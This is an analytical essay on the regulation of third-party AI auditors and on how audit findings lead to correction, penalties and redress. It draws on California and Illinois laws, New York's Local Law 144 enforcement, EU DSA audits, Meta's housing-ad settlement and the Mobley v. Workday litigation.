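California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Neither law requires companies to be audited.

The first, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs for its AI to comply with state law.

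An auditor can register without passing an exam. Applicants list any certifications they hold, describe their services in up to 500 words, and submit their standard procedure, including the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about their accuracy. The agency must state on its website that registration isn't an endorsement. Auditors must assemble a team with the right skills for each audit, but the agency doesn't test this in advance.

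The rules on conduct are more demanding:

- Auditors can't have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Ordinary payment for the audit doesn't count.
- They can't evaluate their own work, such as controls they designed for the client.
- They can't seek or accept a job with the client during the audit.
- They can't assign anyone who had a significant role in the audited work as an employee of the client in the past 12 months.
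- They have to tell the client what they couldn't check, including gaps in their access, and keep their evidence for ten years.

An earlier draft also banned auditors from joining the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final version does not. The audit report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Supervision depends mostly on complaints. Anyone can report misconduct, and auditors can't punish employees for doing so. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The auditor first gets a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The law sets no fines of its own and doesn't require routine inspections, so a careless auditor whose clients are happy could go unnoticed for years.

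Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules automatically satisfy the law's requirements on independence and competence, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This avoids duplicating a system of discipline that already works. But the exemption also seems to cover any extra professional standards that the agency adopts later. If the agency decided that auditors needed specific training in AI, accountants could argue that the requirement didn't apply to them.

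The second law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates a higher tier of auditors, called "independent verification organisations", that the agency designates as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, with help from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It has to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate".

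A designated organisation may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result. It must not depend on the company for its operations or management. The organisation can lose its designation for reasons including false statements in audit reports, poor records, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

Earlier versions would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. In the final law, an audit that follows the agency's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. This seems a clear improvement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment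 could protect AI companies more than the public, as would happen if a developer could buy this presumption from a lenient certifier.

### Illinois's annual audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires some AI companies to hire an outside auditor every year. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies.

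The Illinois act deals with catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, so it wouldn't lead to a bias audit of a hiring tool. But it is a useful test of how to regulate auditors. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act goes further than the AI safety laws in California and New York, which don't require outside audits.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's safety and transparency requirements, including the requirement to follow a safety framework it writes itself. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. The audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The audit provisions don't create a licence for auditors or a body to inspect them, so the company initially decides who is competent.

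Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the audit's result. The act doesn't specify whether a large consulting contract counts as a financial interest. California's rule against auditors reviewing their own work is clearer.

The company must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but can require the auditor to read it on the premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted version. State officials also get a redacted version, although another clause refers to unredacted copies in their possession. If they see only what the company leaves in, they will struggle to judge whether the auditor did a good job.

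Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

| | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit? | Anyone who registers | Auditors the state designates as experts | A competent outsider whom the company chooses |
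| Who checks the auditor? | The state agency, mostly after complaints, or the accountancy board | The state agency | No dedicated body |
| What is a conflict? | Ties likely to impair independence, reviewing one's own work, and some job moves | Control by the client, or pay that depends on the result | A financial interest on either side, or pay that depends on the result |
| What are the penalties? | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement | Suspension or loss of designation | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
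| When does it start? | 1 January 2029 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Must anyone hire an auditor? | No | No | Yes |

The first Illinois audits will therefore come a year before California's registration requirement takes effect. Even then, an auditor won't need to register in California to check compliance with Illinois law.

Virginia, a third state, may go further by licensing independent verifiers. It has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects a bill in early 2027.

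### The White House accord and federal bills

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord with large AI companies. It calls on them to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check that the controls work. A committee of independent board members is supposed to oversee the findings and the company's response.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter qualifications. But the gap would let a company hire the firm that designed its safety controls to assess them, and claim to have kept its commitment. California's registration law would forbid this for a covered audit.

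Congress hasn't filled the gap. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* listed federal bills alongside the new state measures, but the federal bills were still only proposals. Ideas under discussion ranged from private verifiers to a government body that would approve AI systems before release.

### Whether demand can create a profession

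Critics often complain that lawmakers are relying on a profession that doesn't exist. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), a column on an accountancy site, makes this argument about the Illinois act, and the California Chamber of Commerce made a similar objection to the registration bill. According to Citizen Portal, the chamber's representative called the bill "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a register without them would create distrust. The chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its point about standards is fair.

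The counterargument is that people won't train as auditors until someone is required to hire them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* treats the delay until 2028 as roughly a year and a half to build up the expertise. Audit firms also like the new laws. BABL AI, which sells AI audits and so has an interest in official recognition, announced its support for an early version of the California register in *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (Werner, 2025).

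Past experience suggests that demand for audits produces auditors fairly quickly but doesn't ensure that their work is good. Gujarat's pollution rules, for example, led to plenty of certified auditors but also many false reports.

Illinois may not create much demand for auditors. If ten companies met its thresholds, there would be ten audits a year, and an auditor that lost one client could lose much of its income. Audits of hiring systems could support a much bigger profession because there are far more employers. But auditors who can calculate selection rates won't necessarily know how to test a model for dangerous abilities, so a single qualification for "AI auditors" would probably be too broad to mean much.

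Governments shouldn't wait for a mature auditing profession before requiring any audits, because the profession would have little reason to develop without them. A law that requires audits should also fund random repeat checks like Gujarat's from the first year. Inspectors would soon learn from these checks which methods produce unreliable results, and could use the findings to write better standards.

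### Journalists and community auditors

ProPublica had no audit licence when it examined COMPAS, and a rule that only licensed auditors could investigate AI would have stopped its work. Costanza-Chock and colleagues warn against accreditation that excludes journalists, independent researchers or community groups, who may have direct experience of a system's harms and a strong motive to expose them.

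California's law probably doesn't restrict most of this work. It bans unregistered audits only of the controls needed to comply with state law, although the Transparency Coalition describes it as a ban on any unregistered AI audit. A reporter who sends a hiring tool pairs of invented CVs is testing the tool's results, not those controls. It is less clear whether the ban covers a community group that obtains a company's internal documents and checks whether its safeguards against bias meet state law. The ban applies to any "person", and the law has no explicit exception for journalism or research. The agency could settle this by writing an exception into its regulations.

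Registration fees could also keep small groups out. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of running an earlier version of the scheme at $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. The agency can charge less, and the final scheme may be cheaper, but fees near that range would exclude most non-profits.

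Licensing auditors can do harm even if unlicensed audits remain legal. A company could dismiss a newspaper's findings because the reporters weren't registered auditors, or a later law could give only registered auditors access to data.

It makes sense to require a licence only for signing audits that the law requires, because companies have a reason to look for a lenient auditor. Anyone should remain free to test a system from outside and publish the results. Raji and colleagues propose accrediting newsrooms and public interest groups to access confidential records. This seems better than reserving access for audit firms or universities, provided that the accrediting body judges applicants on their methods and security and keeps the fees low.

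## From audit findings to correction, penalties and redress

Publishing an audit doesn't oblige the audited company to act on its findings. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

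Suppose an auditor reports that a CV tool puts 12% of men but only 8% of women on the first page of candidates, which is often the only page recruiters read. The report informs outsiders about the tool, which is only the first part of accountability as Bovens defines it. Nobody with authority has questioned the vendor or judged its answers, and the vendor may lose nothing by staying silent.

### Six steps after a finding

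Several things have to go right before a finding like this helps job applicants:

| Step | What should happen | How it often fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | People outside the company learn of the finding | The company keeps the report private |
| Response | The company accepts the finding or explains why it disagrees | It says nothing, or answers an easier criticism |
| Repair | The company changes the tool or how staff use it | It improves the statistic but not the outcome for applicants |
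| Re-test | Someone independent measures the changed system | The company checks its own repair |
| Sanction | A regulator or court penalises a company that broke the law | The law sets no limit, or nobody enforces it |
| Remedy | The people harmed get a new decision or compensation | Nobody knows who they are |

Confirming a repair can take far more data than finding the fault. In the earlier example, 500 men and 500 women competed for 100 first-page places, and the two groups' rates were 12% and 8%. If the vendor fixed the tool perfectly, each group's true rate would be 10%. In a second test of the same size, the 95% margin of error for the gap would be about 3.7 percentage points, almost as large as the original 4-point gap. To reduce the margin to one point, the auditor would need about 7,000 people in each group.

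Compensating applicants is also difficult. With equal selection rates, 50 women would have reached the first page instead of 40, but the rates don't show which ten missed out. The employer could invite all 460 women who didn't reach the first page to apply again, although it may already have filled the jobs.

### Which audits lead to change

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) studied which features of audits lead to accountability. They reviewed 341 academic papers on auditing from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, civil society, government, law firms, consulting agencies and audits published by companies.

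Journalists' audits have been judged the most effective. Investigations by the newsrooms ProPublica and The Markup prompted lawsuits, new rules and changes to products. Campaign groups often got results through the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union, for instance, won an injunction that stopped Idaho from using an algorithm to cut support for people with developmental disabilities.

Academics more often stopped at measurement. Among papers that audited a product, model or algorithm, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned some form of "bias" and only 14% mentioned "accountability". The effects of consulting firms' audits were mostly unclear. HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces around the time ORCAA audited it, but Birhane and colleagues point out that a privacy group had already filed a formal complaint with the Federal Trade Commission.

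In the audits that worked, the auditors tended to name a particular system, what should change and who should change it. They also planned how to publicise the findings and often worked with the people affected. These choices seemed to matter more than whether the auditor came from inside or outside the company, or whether the audit took place before or after launch.

This is useful advice, but the comparison between fields is uneven. Birhane and colleagues searched academic conferences systematically but took their journalism examples from two of the most prominent outlets, so they would have missed many newspaper investigations that nobody acted on. They also counted media coverage as impact, which journalists can achieve more easily than academics. Journalists' audits may still be more effective on average, but this review can't show by how much.

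### Gender Shades and the follow-up

Two audits of software that guesses a person's sex from a photo offer better evidence about the effects of publicity. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. They used 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They sent the companies their results before publishing.

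In August 2018, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit hadn't covered. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) gives the results:

| Error rate | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
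| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |

All three companies named in the original audit had greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, did about as badly as those three had a year earlier.

Publicity may not have caused the whole difference. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their error rates might also have been falling, from an even worse starting point. Buolamwini and Gebru also didn't choose the three companies at random. And a company that knew which photos the auditors used could improve its results on those photos without doing as well on others.

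The timing suggests the audit had an effect. All three companies released new versions within seven months, and the biggest improvements were for the group the audit had highlighted. IBM also responded directly with its own test of a new version. Publicity probably caused much of the improvement, although the two audits can't separate its effect from that of ordinary technical progress.

IBM's test also shows why someone other than the developer should check a correction. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar set of photos, far below the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini found in the follow-up. IBM had counted only the guesses its software made with at least 99% confidence, whereas they counted every guess.

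### How New York City missed problems

Publicity is less useful against companies the public has never heard of, so enforcement depends more on regulators. In New York City, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025.

The department had reviewed 32 companies' bias audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper. These weren't proven violations, and one company could have had several, but the difference is too large for a few borderline cases to explain. City staff hadn't used the department's own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help deciding whether companies had broken the law.

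The complaints system was also unreliable. When state auditors called the city's 311 helpline about automated hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the department received very few complaints and hadn't checked whether the helpline was passing them on. It could therefore have concluded that applicants were satisfied when their complaints may not have been getting through.

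The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask companies to demonstrate their tools. The demonstrations could be especially useful, since staff can't tell from a website how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

Some signs of change appeared in 2026. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among the early priorities of the new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated tools affect employees. But Cunningham and Witt still described "quiet enforcement activity" in August. The department can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, and employers will probably judge its new approach by whether it uses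 that power.

Even perfect enforcement of Local Law 144 would mainly produce more audits and notices, since the law sets no minimum impact ratio.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act also makes the company respond to the audit. Under Article 37, the largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. The procedure works like this:

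1. The platform hires an auditor and gives it access to data, premises and staff.
2. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.
3. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor recommends specific changes and a timetable.
4. The platform has one month to adopt an implementation report. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any alternative measures.
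5. Within three months of receiving the audit, the platform publishes both reports. It can remove confidential material from the public version, but must send the full version to the European Commission and its national regulator.

The requirement to respond is an improvement on New York's law because a platform can't ignore a recommendation, and a regulator can compare the platform's reasons for not acting from one year to the next. But only a regulator or court, not the auditor, can force the platform to change anything, and a negative opinion doesn't automatically lead to a fine.

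The auditor's independence is also limited because the platform chooses and pays it. The fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have done other work on the audited matters in the previous 12 months. Birhane and colleagues class these auditors as internal because they have a contract with the platform.

Before the audits began, the German Marshall Fund objected that auditors would check a platform's risk assessment without having to carry out their own. If the platform overlooked a risk, the auditor might overlook it too. The Commission's later rules for auditors partly address this by requiring them to examine how diligently the platform looked for risks.

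Platforms published the first round of audit reports in late 2024. Accounting firms did much of the work, with EY auditing Google's and Meta's platforms. The auditors' opinions are hard to compare because the Act's requirements are broad and auditors have to decide what counts as meeting them. For example, two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a platform had done enough to protect children.

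The first fine under the Act didn't result from these audits. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports came out. Its €120 million fine in December 2025 is therefore weak evidence of whether Article 37 works. The audits may have led to changes inside companies, or helped regulators decide what to investigate next, but both effects are hard to see from outside.

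### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department was much more specific. The department had accused Meta of using algorithms that discriminated in deciding who saw housing ads. Journalists and academics, including Ali and colleagues in their audit of Facebook's job ads, had found similar problems for years.

According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, Meta had to stop using one of its audience-selection tools for housing ads, build a system to reduce disparities and pay a penalty of $115,054. The penalty was the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time, but the required changes mattered far more, since Meta's revenue in 2022 was about $117 billion, or roughly $115,054 every 31 seconds.

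The settlement measures each ad's *variance*:

variance = ½ × Σ | group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the ad's views |,

where the sum covers all the groups. The eligible audience means the people the advertiser's settings allow to see the ad, weighted by how many ads they saw on Meta in the previous 30 days. If men and women each make up half of this audience but an ad gets 40% of its views from men and 60% from women, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10 percentage points.

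Meta didn't have to meet the limits for every ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, list the agreed targets for housing ads with at least 300 views:

| | Share of ads with a variance of 10 points or less | Share of ads with a variance of 5 points or less |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 90.2% | 78.3% |
| Race, estimated from names and postcodes | 80.1% | 56.8% |

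The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results every four months. In one September-to-December period, Meta narrowly met both targets for race, with 81.3% and 58.8%, according to Guidehouse. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but this is limited confirmation because they used data that Meta had supplied. Guidehouse couldn't inspect Meta's internal data and didn't run test ads. Meta had also proposed Guidehouse for the role, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and paid for its work.

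Meta could also meet the targets without helping many people because, as Imana and colleagues point out, the formula counts views rather than people. If half of the eligible audience are women, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero, because half of its views come from women.

The targets also count small and large ads equally, and they let Meta exceed the 10-point race limit for about 19% of ads. The researchers used nearly 33,000 political ads as a stand-in for housing ads and found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all views. Meta could therefore meet the target while exceeding the limit for all of those ads. The researchers had no evidence that Meta did this, but Guidehouse's standard check wouldn't have revealed it.

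Imana and colleagues then tested the system with 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad so that Meta would apply the new system to it. They didn't use real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to label those, and one ad in each pair had to go without the label.

The system seemed to work for race. In all 18 pairs that measured it, the variance was above 10 points for the unlabelled ad and below 10 for the labelled one. But this result is partly circular. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the labelled ads' average results. Those ads were therefore likely to have a low variance as long as their results were similar to one another. The test still shows that the label changed who saw the ads.

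Equal treatment also meant that the labelled ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12.0% more per person reached. In four of six comparisons for a hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less. Narrowing a gap by showing fewer people an opportunity is a weak remedy. The researchers also tried an alternative that split the ad budget, which reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less than Meta's system.

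Meta had voluntarily extended its system to job and credit ads, without the settlement's targets. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as a housing ad, 43% to 44% of its views came from Black users. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% with no label. The test used only one ad, shown to three audiences, but it suggests that the binding targets made a difference.

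The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026. Unless oversight was extended, Meta no longer has to meet the settlement's targets. A sensible regulator would have set targets for the number of people reached and kept checking for some time after Meta first met them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

None of the changes to Meta's system compensated people who had missed a housing ad. Compensation is more realistic when a government has records of the people it harmed, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

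The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded that they repay their benefits over small mistakes. Many owed tens of thousands of euros as a result. The authority used a risk model to select applications for closer checks, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament spent years uncovering what had happened. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. After a parliamentary inquiry in December 2020, the government promised affected parents at least €30,000 each and resigned the following month. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. By then the tax authority had stopped using the model.

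This is accountability in Bovens's full sense, with parliament and the regulator acting as forums. But it came after parents had spent years in debt, and many then waited years for compensation.

The model was also only part of the problem. Officials and courts enforced strict repayment rules that turned minor errors into huge debts. An auditor who removed nationality from the model would have left those rules in place.

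### Mobley v. Workday

A rejected applicant can sue without waiting for a regulator or a parliamentary inquiry. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. He says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Lawsuits like his matter more now that federal agencies are retreating from disparate-impact enforcement.

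In May 2025 a federal court in California provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of a larger group. According to the order in Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the applicants share the central question of whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on people over 40. Suing as a group makes a claim affordable for someone who could not pay for an expert analysis alone. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from lawyers for the applicants.

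Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had taken the same view. The judge disagreed and allowed the claims. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in June she also let claims under California law continue, and that in July she refused Workday permission to appeal immediately.

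The applicants have had less success in getting evidence. On 29 May 2026 the court ruled that Workday didn't have to hand over its customers' applicant data. Under Workday's contracts, the data belongs to the employers, so the court decided that Workday didn't control it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The applicants may have to seek it from the employers instead, which would be slow if many are involved.

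The court also let Workday withhold its bias-testing data. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Workday's lawyers had curated the data, and the court considered it protected by attorney-client privilege. This privilege normally covers confidential communications made to seek or give legal advice.

According to Houston Harbaugh, the applicants had argued that Workday gave up this protection by advertising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet" and by sharing some test data with an outside auditor. Their arguments failed, so Workday can tell customers that it tests for bias without showing the results to the applicants suing it.

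By July 2026, more than three years after Mobley sued Workday, no court had decided whether the company's tools discriminate. A lawsuit can end in compensation and an order to change a product, which few auditors can offer, but it depends on persistent applicants, competent lawyers and access to data. In January, the judge in this case said evidence suggested the applicants' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

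### Audit-washing

*Audit-washing* means using a weak or narrow audit to claim assurance that it doesn't provide. HireVue, for example, used an audit of one product to reassure people about its assessments in general. The German Marshall Fund adds that people had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the audit report, so they couldn't freely discuss whether it supported HireVue's claims.

The problem is older than AI auditing. The US Federal Trade Commission often requires companies to get outside assessments after privacy violations. One assessment suggested that Google had complied perfectly, even though courts had ruled against the company over its services during the same period. The assessors had checked Google against goals it had largely set itself.

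A company can benefit in this way even from a harsh audit. Meta's civil rights auditors described some of its decisions in 2020 as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Meta's chief operating officer welcomed the report as the start of a journey but said the company wouldn't make every change the auditors wanted. Meta could take credit for inviting criticism without committing to act on it. It did make some changes, such as hiring a senior official for civil rights, so it would be unfair to call the whole exercise audit-washing.

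A reader can often spot audit-washing by comparing the company's claim with the system, version and period the audit covered. It also helps to look for a list of the auditor's recommendations and what the company did about each one. If a company advertises an audit but won't say what the auditor recommended, the audit deserves little weight.

### Whether companies should have to publish

Mandatory publication would make audit-washing harder. It would also stop employers from publishing only their clean audits, as some probably did in New York, and let researchers find errors that a regulator missed.

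The main objection to making companies publish what they find is a realistic one: they will stop looking for problems. DLA Piper advises employers to consider having lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their bias audits, and the Workday ruling makes that advice look sensible. A company that fears lawsuits could also hire a lenient auditor or ask narrower questions.

Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose 100 employers each have a tool with one serious fault:

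| | Faults found | Share of those that employers fix | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private audits | 80 | 30% | 24 |
| Published audits, with somewhat lenient auditors | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Published audits, with very lenient auditors | 20 | 90% | 18 |

Publication can therefore be worth some loss of candour, but only if auditors still find a reasonable number of faults. So publication is much more attractive when a regulator assigns the auditor and sets the scope, because companies then have fewer ways to avoid unfavourable findings.

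One proposal would protect companies from liability for what they discover in their own audits. Full immunity seems too generous, since a company could test a tool, learn that it discriminates and keep using it. Connecticut has chosen a more limited incentive for employers. Cunningham and Witt explain that, under a law that takes effect in October 2027, courts can consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, but using an automated tool is not a defence. An employer that tests its tools and fixes them should therefore be in a better position than one that never tests them.

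It makes sense to treat legally required audits differently from a company's own exploratory tests. Companies should have to publish the results of required audits, the auditor's recommendations and their response to each one. They could get perhaps 60 days' notice before publication to correct errors and start repairs, much as Buolamwini and Gebru told companies about their findings in advance.

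Exploratory tests could stay out of the public report as long as the company keeps the records and regulators can inspect them. Courts should still be able to get the underlying selection data, whether the vendor or the employer holds it. Otherwise a company could hide evidence of discrimination by having its lawyers organise the tests.
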